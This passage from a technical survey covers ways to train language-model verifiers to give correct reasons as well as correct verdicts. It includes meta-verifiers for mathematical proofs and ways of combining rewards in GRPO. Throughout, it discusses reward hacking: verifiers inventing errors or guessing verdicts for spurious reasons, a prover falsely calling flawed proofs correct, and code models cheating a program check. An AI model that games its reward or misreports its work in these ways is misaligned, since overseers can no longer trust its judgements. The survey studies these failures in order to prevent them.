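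Lai and colleagues decided which reasons counted as wrong by comparing each critique with a reference judgement written by Gemini 3 Pro. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged several annotators' remarks. For datasets that contain only a preference label, it received the label and explained it. A model then identified the decisive reasons in the reference judgement and decided, yes or no, whether the verifier's critique named them. Rationale Consistency measures how many of the human reasons a verifier finds, whereas this test covers only the decisive ones. Gemini 3 Pro ran the test during evaluation and agreed well with human checkers on 53 examples (F1 of 0.90). The cheaper gpt-oss-120b ran it during training.

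The R-Align reward is 1 if both the verdict and the reasons are right, and 0 otherwise. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO. These are the results on HelpSteer3:

| Verifier | Training | Right verdicts | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Score-only reward | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% |
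| Qwen3-14B | None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Score-only reward | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

With the larger model, the score-only reward improved verdicts but made the reasons worse, as the Qwen team also found. The smaller model didn't follow this pattern. Its spurious correctness fell slightly on this benchmark and rose by only one or two points on two others, so reasons often get worse under this reward, but not always. Better reasons also need not bring better verdicts. Compared with the score-only reward, R-Align cut the smaller model's spurious correctness by ten points, but the model's accuracy hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks.

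The verifier's reasons mattered more when it served as a judge. Lai and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B with each verifier and averaged each copy's results on eight benchmarks. Before this training, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.9.

| Verifier used as judge | Untrained | Score-only reward | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter verifier was a slightly worse judge after score-only training. R-Align did not help on every task. With the smaller verifier, the trained model scored lower than its score-only counterpart on following precise instructions (26.9 against 30.3) and on long conversations (51.7 against 55.0).

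Across the verifiers tested, the average correlated strongly (0.947) with the share of HelpSteer3 pairs on which both the verdict and the reasons were right, but only weakly (0.366) with verdict accuracy. There were too few verifiers for the exact figures to mean much, but the gap between them is large.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, found a sharper decline in a verifier that already gave good reasons. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to list the important differences between two responses, turn them into a rubric and judge by it. Then they continued with reinforcement learning and tested the verifier on HelpSteer3:

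| Training | Right verdicts | Reference reasons found | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then score-only reward | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then combined reward | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Score-only training raised verdict accuracy by 0.6 points but doubled spurious correctness. It also lowered accuracy on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%, which suggests that the shortcuts the model learned fail when style is misleading. A language model wrote the reference reasons, so these figures depend on what that model treated as important.

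Average precision doesn't penalize extra claims at the end of a list, so Chen and colleagues also capped the number of claims their reward counts. If the reference has four reasons, only the verifier's first four claims count. Without this cap, the verifier listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair instead of 3.3.

### A looser match

The method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF) is less strict. GPT-5 mini picks out the core arguments in the verifier's critique and the annotators' remarks, then calculates an F1 score from the matches. A correct verdict earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if the F1 score is above 0.5, while a wrong verdict earns 0.

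Suppose again that there are four human reasons and that the verifier gives five, with the matching ones first and a right verdict:

| Matching reasons | Average precision × verdict | F1 | RM-NLHF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1 + λ |
| 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 + λ |

The Qwen team's reward rises with every match, while RM-NLHF has a single threshold. RM-NLHF also still rewards lucky guesses, unlike R-Align and the Qwen team's reward. This is a weakness because lucky guesses are common. On HelpSteer3, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter verifier trained with a score-only reward.

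F1 penalises invented issues wherever they appear in the list. The researchers first tried recall, but the verifier learned to write far too many criticisms. Even with F1, it learned to repeat the same criticism during long training, so GPT-5 mini now checks for repetition first and scores repetitive critiques 0.

Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human remarks. For the rest, a second model, MetaRM, predicted the reward, and the researchers kept updating MetaRM as the verifier changed. In a smaller experiment without MetaRM, they gave the bonus on the half of the data that had remarks and used a score-only reward on the other half. This worked worse than a score-only reward on all the data, perhaps because identical critiques received different rewards in the two halves.

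Adding the bonus raised the 7-billion-parameter verifier's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, which does not match its individual benchmark results.) A model trained with this verifier won 52.3% and lost 39.4% of its comparisons against a model trained with a score-only verifier.

The RM-NLHF verifier also used a wider vocabulary in its critiques, with 4,436 different adjectives and verbs compared with 1,633 for the score-only verifier. It used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the score-only verifier relied more on "comprehensive" and "clear". This fits the one-sided praise the Qwen team found.

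### Reasons that the annotators did not give

Reference reasons, like reference issues, can leave out valid points. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Judging the Justification* and add that a critique can resemble the reference but rest on unsupported claims.

The Qwen team's examples show this problem. In one, two responses describe the moves of a video-game character called Valencia, and response B misspells her name as "Valcia". The verifier cited this error both before and after training, but the annotators' three reasons don't include it, so citing it never earned credit.

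Lai and colleagues reply that strong models rarely fail their test. GPT-5 with extended reasoning had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3, which suggests that capable judges converge on the same decisive reasons. This argument is only partly convincing, because Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and judged the matches, and models can overlook the same issues. The argument also applies only to decisive reasons. The best models' Rationale Consistency of about 0.4 implies that they miss more than half of the reasons annotators list, or describe them too vaguely to count.

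Measures that need no reference give better evidence. One-sided praise is a poor reason to prefer a response, regardless of what the annotators wrote, and it more than tripled under the score-only reward. Some reasons are also false. Sun and colleagues give an example in which the question is how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Response A gives the correct answer, 6.62 hours, and response B gives about five minutes. One critique rightly preferred A but described B's answer as "factually correct".

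DeCert scores a critique without reference reasons. It checks whether the claims are supported, whether they cover the main issues and whether they justify the verdict. When several critiques reach the same right verdict, DeCert trains the verifier to prefer the highest-scoring one over the lowest-scoring one. Although training used no human reasons, the average precision of the verifier's reasons, measured against the human reasons in HelpSteer3, rose from 0.206 to 0.262. Sound reasons and annotators' reasons therefore overlap, at least in part.

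But DeCert also needs a list of the main issues, which it gets from a language model. When Sun and colleagues compared such lists with 500 human-annotated examples, GPT-4o had found only about 30% of the issues that humans had identified. Human lists are therefore still useful for showing what a verifier has missed.

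## Can a second model check the issues during training?

Meta-verifiers are models that check a verifier's critiques during training, and developers have built two kinds for mathematical proofs. In DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues released in November 2025, the meta-verifier receives only the problem, the proof and the critique. In *AdvancedMathBench*, from July 2026, it also receives experts' comments on the proof. A critique can invent an error or miss a real one, and the two designs differ in which of these mistakes they can penalize.

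### Checking claims without reference issues

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, favouring olympiad problems that ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, using the verifier's rubric.

At first, the verifier was trained with GRPO on the product of two rewards. The format reward is 1 if the output contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The score reward is 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, as in the GRPO example. Neither reward depends on whether the cited issues are real, so the verifier can invent errors in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward if its score is correct.

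To close this loophole, mathematicians also rated a set of the verifier's critiques:

| Rating | Critique |
|---|---|
| 1 | All cited issues are real, and the score fits them |
| 0.5 | Only some of the cited issues are real, or all are real but the score or the wording is wrong |
| 0 | None of the cited issues is real |

The meta-verifier learned to predict these ratings, again through GRPO. It first describes any problems in the critique and then rates it. Its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

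$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the factors multiply, a zero in any of them wipes out the whole reward. For the flawed solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x, a meta-verifier that applies its rubric correctly would lead to these rewards:

| Cited issues | Score | Score reward | Rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors at steps 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
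| Real error at step 3 only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real error at step 3, invented one at step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented error at step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A verifier no longer benefits from inventing an error. But it is not penalized for missing the error at step 5, because the one at step 3 is enough to justify the score. In the last row, the meta-verifier gives its top rating to a critique that calls a flawed solution perfect. The prompt tells it to accept a critique that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones, so that it only has to check the errors a critique reports.

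The rating rewards the precision of the cited issues and ignores their recall. Only the score reward encourages the verifier to find errors, and only until it has found enough to give the right score. That may be enough for grading, but not for repairing a proof.

### A rating of 0.96 from the model that gave the reward

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. If every rating was 0, 0.5 or 1, the share of critiques with any fault fell from between 15% and 30% to between 4% and 8%.

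These ratings come from the meta-verifier, whose approval the training rewarded. The rise shows that the verifier learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier accepts, that this skill carries over to new proofs, and that scoring accuracy did not fall. It does not show that mathematicians would have seen the same improvement. If the meta-verifier too often agrees when a critique calls a step insufficiently justified, training would encourage such complaints, and the rating would count them as correct. Mathematicians could check whether the critiques improved by rating ones from before and after training without knowing which were which.

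The average rating also doesn't measure how many issues the verifier misses. But the unchanged scores rule out the extreme case, in which the verifier reports no issues and calls every proof correct.

Rewarding correct issues did not make the scores more accurate here, though it usually improved the verdicts of pairwise verifiers. The later verifier also practised rating critiques, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. With that practice, a single model could both grade work and rate critiques.

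### Is it easier to check an issue than to find one?

A meta-verifier is useful only if it judges a claimed error more reliably than the verifier finds one. Shao and colleagues argue that it should, because finding an error means searching the whole proof, while checking a claim means looking at one place. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tested how well the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b judges whole research-level proofs and specific errors that a model had proposed in such proofs. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The gap is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable because proofs and proposed errors are different kinds of test case.

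Their system, OSVerify, separates the two tasks. A proposer looks for errors in the whole proof, then in each half and each quarter, always with the full text available. A validator then labels each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. It repeats this 16 times per error, and the proof's rejection score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any error receives:

$$s(x, y) = \max_{e \in G(x,y)} p(\text{substantial} \mid x, y, e)$$

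Here *x* is the problem, *y* is the proof and *G*(*x*, *y*) is the set of proposed errors. Taking the maximum makes sense because one substantial error invalidates a proof. It also means that one false error is enough to reject a valid proof if the validator accepts it.

Nie and colleagues wanted to spare mathematicians from reading flawed proofs without throwing away valid ones. They therefore measured how many flawed proofs each method rejects when it may reject at most 5% of the valid ones. These are the results with gpt-oss-120b:

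| Method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Each threshold was chosen on the same proofs used for testing, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. Training the validator matters most when the limit on rejecting valid proofs is strict. If the system may not reject any valid proofs, the untrained validator can't reject any of the flawed Putnam proofs, while the trained one rejects 85.8%.

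The researchers' method for labeling the training data falls between the two meta-verifier designs. A valid proof has no substantial errors, so every error proposed for one became a negative example. For flawed proofs, an untrained validator received the reference answer and, if available, the grading guideline, and judged each proposed error five times. Errors it called substantial at least three times became positive examples, and the researchers discarded the rest. The trained validator uses neither the reference answer nor the guideline, so they are needed only to produce the labels.

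Training the validator did not help on Hard2Verify. According to Nie and colleagues, the untrained validator already confirmed as flawed nearly all the proofs in which the proposer had found a real error. A better validator cannot catch an error that the proposer missed, and neither can a better meta-verifier.

Finding errors without reference material remains hard. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* had models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, in which people had planted errors. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the best model reached 0.53. Giving the models both raised their average kappa by 0.06, but every model stayed below 0.70.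 Some smaller models did worse with the extra material because they often could not follow the reference solution.

Fine-tuning did not remove this dependence on references. Ospanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on synthetic flawed proofs. When the model had the reference material, training raised its agreement with the intended grades from 0.36 to 0.47. Without the material, agreement rose from −0.11 to 0.06, which is still close to chance.

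### A prover that assesses its own proofs

Shao and colleagues built their verifier in order to train a proof generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and evaluate it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the self-assessment along with the proof:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, s + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}\big)$$

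Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score that the generator gives itself, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the self-assessment. The formula gives these rewards if the format is right:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-assessment | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No issues, score 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | Cites the real error, score 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | No issues, score 1 | 0.50 |
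| 0 | Cites the real error, score 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | No issues, score 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, the generator earns more reward for admitting an error than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. The penalty for falsely claiming correctness comes entirely from the score term, because the meta-verifier accepts critiques that report no errors. The scheme also depends on the verifier, because if it misses a flaw and scores the proof 1, the generator earns the full reward for calling that proof correct.

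The finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. Mathematicians graded its best proofs independently of the verifier and meta-verifier, so these results are better evidence that the training rewards tracked correctness than the 0.96 is. But the system also generated many proofs and revised them repeatedly, so how much the meta-verifier contributed is unknown.

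In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) later trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra to write proofs. They largely followed the same reward design but dropped the reward for self-assessment, changing the weights from 0.76 and 0.24 to 1 and 0. Their system scored 30 out of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. This shows that a prover can reach that level without the self-assessment reward, but not whether keeping it would have helped.

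Moshkov and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach one version of the model to check critiques. Of the 414,890 training examples, 236,360 were judgements of proofs and 52,016 were judgements of critiques or self-assessments, all written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As a generator improves, its mistakes become subtler, and the verifier needs new labelled proofs to keep up. Shao and colleagues found that showing people several of the verifier's critiques made labelling faster. Then they automated the rest of the process:

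1. The verifier writes *n* independent critiques of a proof.
2. For each critique that reports issues, the model runs *m* checks. The critique counts as valid if a majority of the checks confirm its findings.
3. A program looks at the critiques that give the lowest score. If at least *k* of them are valid, the proof receives that score. If none of the critiques contains a valid issue, the proof receives a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

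Suppose the verifier writes eight critiques of the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x. Three of them give a score of 0, one gives 0.5 and four give 1. Two of the critiques that give 0 cite the division by x, and the checks confirm them. The third cites an invented sign error, and the checks reject it. If *k* is 2, the solution gets the label 0, even though half of the critiques cite no error. If *k* is 3, the solution goes to an expert or is dropped from the data.

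Repetition makes both stages more reliable. If one critique has a 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of 16 critiques catches it is 97%. If one check is wrong 20% of the time, a majority of five checks is wrong about 6% of the time. These figures assume that attempts fail independently. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, all 16 critiques will miss it, and the proof will be labelled 1. Training on that label then rewards the verifier for missing the error again.

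In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement when they checked, but give no figures. The procedure would not work with a meta-verifier that needs expert annotations, because a newly generated proof has none.

### Checking critiques against expert annotations

*AdvancedMathBench* includes VerifierBench, which tests verifiers on 888 model-written proofs for problems ranging from undergraduate exercises to doctoral qualifying exams. Experts with PhD-level training read each proof and recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it. A fatal error breaks the whole argument, and a recoverable error is a local slip that a small correction would fix. The experts also explained their assessment in a comment.

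One of the proofs is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. Step 9 shows that any shortest curve must be a circle, then makes a fatal error by concluding that the circle is the shortest without proof that a shortest curve exists. A verifier that found only the sign error would get full marks on a benchmark that tests only for the first error, whether or not that error is fatal.

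The meta-verifier, gpt-oss-120b, compares each critique with the experts' annotations. A cited issue counts as a match if it names the same step, gives essentially the same reason and has support in the text of the proof. The critique then receives one of four scores:

| Score | Critique |
|---|---|
| 1 | Right verdict, all relevant errors found, no significant false claims |
| 0.75 | Right verdict and first fatal error found, but some recoverable errors missed or a few false claims |
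| 0.5 | Right verdict, but a poor match with the experts' reasons |
| 0 | Wrong verdict |

If a proof has only recoverable errors, a score of 0.75 requires finding some of them. Checking this against the experts' annotations is fairly easy, and gpt-oss-120b agreed with human assessments 96.7% of the time. The same model was among the weakest when it had to verify the proofs itself.

The table shows balanced F1, which combines accuracy on valid and on flawed proofs, for five of the 11 models tested:

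| Model | Verdict only | Reasons and locations too |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

Nearly all of the average 9.0-point fall comes from flawed proofs, where the average score dropped from 57.5 to 45.2, because accepting a valid proof requires no list of errors. A correct verdict keeps at least half of its credit, so a model whose reasons for rejecting flawed proofs were always wrong would lose only half of its score on them. The drop therefore understates how often the reasons are wrong. However, some of the lost credit is for overlooking a recoverable error rather than for giving a wrong reason.

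Models also differ in the mistakes they make. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of these it treated something harmless, such as a routine omission, as a real error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs. Intern-S2-Preview, a smaller open-weight model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones. For both models, the most common missed error was an unjustified logical leap.

To see how much the annotations change a training reward, suppose that experts mark step 3 of the solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x as the first fatal error:

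| Cited issues | Score | Reward without reference issues | Reward with reference issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by x at step 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing root −2 at step 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invented error at step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the reward with reference issues penalises the verifier for missing the division by x. But it gives the same 0.5 to a verifier that invents an error, while Shao and colleagues' product gives 0. This leniency comes from the choice of scale and has little to do with the annotations, since the researchers could have set the third level to 0.

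The meta-verifier has to treat the experts' annotations as the truth and may not regrade the proof. If the experts overlooked a recoverable error before the first fatal one, a verifier that reports it is marked down for a false claim. Shao and colleagues' meta-verifier, by contrast, could recognise such an error as real.

### Better reasons or better-balanced data?

*AdvancedMathBench* also includes an experiment that compares a verdict reward with one for the rationale. The researchers trained Intern-S2-Preview, which has 35 billion parameters, with GRPO. One version got a reward for the right verdict only, and another got the four-level score from the meta-verifier. They then improved the second version in stages and tested the verdicts on 94 proofs that they had kept out of training:

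| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Verdict reward | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Rationale reward | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| + more expert annotations | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| + repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| + agreement of eight passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

For comparison, GPT-5.5 reached 70.6 on the same proofs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 69.9.

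The rationale reward gave verdicts that were 2.6 points better than those from the verdict reward. The difference is almost entirely in the flawed proofs, where the rejection rate is 4.8 points higher. There are only 94 proofs in total, so this is a difference of fewer than five proofs, however many of them are flawed. If 60 were flawed, a rejection rate of about 70% would have a standard error of around six points. Testing both versions on the same proofs removes some of this noise, but chance could still explain the gap. The direction agrees with the results for pairwise verifiers. The table covers only verdicts, so it does not show whether the rationale reward improved the cited issues, which was its more direct purpose.

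The balance between valid and flawed proofs mattered much more. Most of the difficult proofs the researchers chose for annotation were flawed. Training on more of them made the verifier reject proofs too readily, so it accepted only 56.8% of the valid ones. To restore the balance, the researchers had the models that wrote the flawed proofs repair them using the experts' corrections. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 checked the results, and the researchers added about 1,200 repaired proofs to the training data as valid examples.

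This step raised balanced F1 by 12.7 points. Part of that gain made up for a drop in the previous step, but the two steps together added 10.1 points, about four times the gain from switching from the verdict reward to the rationale reward. Balanced F1 is sensitive to this kind of change because low accuracy on either valid or flawed proofs pulls it down. An experiment on issue rewards therefore has to use the same mix of valid and flawed proofs for every reward, or differences in the mix could easily hide the effect of the reward.

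### Accepting a proof only if every pass agrees

In the last row of the table, the verifier judges each proof eight times, and a single objection is enough to reject the proof. The reason for this rule, known as pessimistic verification, is that the verifier may catch a subtle error in only a few of its eight attempts.

The verifier accepted 81.4% of valid proofs in one pass, and still accepted 79.4% when all eight passes had to accept the proof. If the passes were independent, the second figure would be only 19%, so the verifier must reach the same judgement about most valid proofs every time. It also repeats its mistakes. 15% of the flawed proofs got through all eight passes, whereas independent passes would have caught practically all of them. Repetition therefore helps only with errors that a verifier notices some of the time.

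The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* applies the same rule after rewriting a proof as self-contained blocks, which a model checks one by one. Another model call then reviews the objections to all the blocks and can dismiss trivial ones, such as typos, before giving a verdict. Here too a model checks the issues, but it does so when the verifier is used, not during training. With more runs, the method finds more of the real errors but its precision falls, because a new run can add objections but cannot withdraw earlier ones.

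Moshkov and colleagues measured the cost of strictness on 300 proofs from their own system. They counted a proof as correct if it got full marks from a jury of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Two versions of Nemotron, one trained with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning, judged each proof eight times:

| Approvals required | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
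|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The researchers deliberately included many difficult proofs with high scores, so the rates would differ for ordinary proofs. Requiring all 16 approvals rejects four out of five correct proofs. That is tolerable during a search, because a rejected proof stays in the pool for the system to revise, while a wrongly accepted proof ends the search. The same rule would be a poor basis for a training reward, because most correct proofs would get none.

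Using two differently trained models also helped. On its own, the fine-tuned version approved eight incorrect proofs in every pass, and the version trained with reinforcement learning flagged six of them. The original Nemotron model, which is more lenient, flagged only two.

Even so, one of the 25 proofs that passed all 16 judgements was completely wrong. It relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and its conclusion has an explicit counterexample. All three versions of Nemotron had given it full marks in every pass. Models from other companies can miss the same errors. At the 2026 IMO, both the system's own verifiers and the jury gave its proofs about 32 points, but the official graders gave 30. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave only one point each. A meta-verifier from a different developer is therefore not an independent check on the verifier,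 though it may be a better check than a second copy of the same model.

### Step labels from a proof checker

A program can supply labels that do not depend on what a model notices. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a formal language whose proofs a computer can check. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, writes a proof in which every step appears in ordinary prose and in Lean. Lean checks the steps in order. All steps before the first failure are labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it are labelled "incorrect". The verifier trains on the prose alone, so it can later judge proofs that have no formal version. The researchers labelled 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs this way, without human annotation.

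A second model is still necessary, because a mathematically correct step can fail in Lean if its code is wrong. The model reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or the code is at fault, and it often gets this wrong. Claude Opus 5 audited 99 of the proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed only one of the 52 labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the types of failure that were mostly about code. Even in the two largest types that they kept, Claude judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Steps that fail in Lean therefore need checking, much like the issues a verifier cites, although steps that pass can be trusted.

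The labels were useful despite this noise. The researchers used them to train Qwen3-4B with GRPO and a reward that depends mostly on labelling the steps correctly and partly on the verdict. On Hard2Verify, the average of the model's accuracy on valid proofs and its accuracy on flawed proofs rose from 37.1% to 72.8%. (The first figure is below 50% because answers that a program could not read counted as wrong.) The same model reached 63.1% when trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels for short solutions. The human labels worked better on ProcessBench, whose solutions resemble those in PRM800K, with an F1 of 83.0 compared with 74.9.

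Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have a model label the same proofs for comparison, so the advantage on Hard2Verify may come from training on full proofs rather than from using Lean. Their reward also depends only on where the errors are, so it does not penalise false explanations, which a meta-verifier can catch.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a proof verifier without checking the issues it cites, relying instead on a large training set whose labels people audited. It rewards the right verdict and adds a language model that judges only how fluent the critique is.

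### Newer models as verifiers

The strongest models in *AdvancedMathBench* were GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested four newer ones, without any special training, next to their own verifier. On Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench, a set of olympiad proofs graded by people, the figures are again averages of the accuracy on valid and flawed proofs. The last column gives the share of proofs in which the model labelled every step correctly, on a benchmark made with Lean:

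| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench | All steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 80.3% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B | 72.8% | 66.4% | 74.7% |

The small verifier is competitive only in the last column, where the test proofs come from the same process as its training data. In one set of runs, the labels from all four large models differed from that benchmark's labels on the same 26 of its 200 proofs. The differences could come from errors that none of the models can detect, or from wrong labels of the kind the audit found.

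Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with frontier models in place of gpt-oss-120b to review 11 recent preprints from OpenAI, each of which claims to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which experts confirmed, though the main results held after corrections. In a paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years, it found a mistake that human reviewers and twelve rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. These individual successes don't provide an error rate, but they suggest that searching for possible errors and checking each one separately still finds mistakes that the newest models miss in an ordinary review.

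## How should rewards for scores and issues be combined?

GRPO uses a single reward for each output, so a developer who can check both the score and the cited issues has to combine the two results by adding them, multiplying them, or doing some of each.

This example compares four reports on the flawed solution to x(x² − 1) = 3x, which the expert scored 0. For simplicity, the score earns 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and the issues earn 1 or 0 in the same way. Adding the two rewards makes each part worth half of the maximum total.

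| Report | Score | Issues | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors at steps 3 and 5, score 0 | Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Invented error at step 2, score 0 | Right | Wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real errors at steps 3 and 5, score 0.5 | Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0 |
| Invented error at step 2, score 0.5 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

If these four reports form a GRPO group, the sums give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The products give +1.73 to the fully correct report and −0.58 to each of the others, so multiplication discourages a half-right report as much as a completely wrong one.

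DeepSeekMath-V2 multiplies its rewards. The average-precision reward for pairwise verifiers has a similar effect, because it is 0 whenever the verdict is wrong.

### When no report gets both parts right

If a second copy of the worst report replaces the best one in the group, the sums are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The products are all 0, so GRPO learns nothing from the group if the rewards are multiplied.

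This can happen often early in training. Suppose a verifier gets the score right 40% of the time and the issues right 10% of the time, independently of each other. Only 4% of reports get both right, so 72% of groups of eight contain no such report, and multiplying the rewards gives no signal in those groups. If the rewards are added instead, all eight totals are equal in less than 1% of groups.

But some of the signal from adding the rewards is harmful. In the group above, the report with an invented error at step 2 gets an advantage of +1, so GRPO makes all of its tokens more likely, including those describing the invented error. With the same assumed rates, 36% of reports have a right score and wrong issues, while only 6% have right issues and a wrong score. Adding the rewards would therefore mostly teach this verifier to give the right score, not to cite the right issues.

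Multiplying the two rewards might also make a verifier too lenient. A report on a correct solution gets both parts right by giving full marks and citing nothing, so most groups contain a report that earns the reward. Most groups for a difficult flawed solution contain no such report, so much of the training signal comes from solutions the verifier should accept. Supervised fine-tuning beforehand reduces this problem. If it raised the share of reports that get both parts right from 4% to 30%, only 6% of groups of eight would have no report that earns the reward.

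*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compared adding two rewards with multiplying them, though for models that write code rather than for verifiers. One reward came from a program that checks the solution, and the other from a discriminator, a model that judges how closely an output resembles human demonstrations. For fixing bugs, the choice made little difference. On a second task, countdown code, the model could easily learn to cheat the program, but the discriminator could easily detect the cheating. A cheating solution still earned a positive reward under addition, but multiplication reduced that reward to 0, and training worked much better.

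The choice matters most when a model can get one reward by a shortcut that the other reward would expose, as when a verifier guesses the score and then invents issues to go with it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, calls this the additive trap and recommends multiplying the other rewards by correctness, so that they count only if the answer is right.

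### Equal totals hide which part was right

If the score and issue rewards are added, the two half-right reports get the same total. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish outputs with equal totals, even when the rewards that make them up differ.

GRPO also loses information about the size of reward differences. Suppose a group has two reports, and one is wrong about everything. The other gets an advantage of +1 whether it is right about both the score and the issues or only about the score, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the two reports' rewards. *GDPO* (2026) points out this problem and normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them.

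Here is the effect on a group of four:

| Report | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| Right score, invented issues | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Right score, invented issues | +0.58 | +0.42 |
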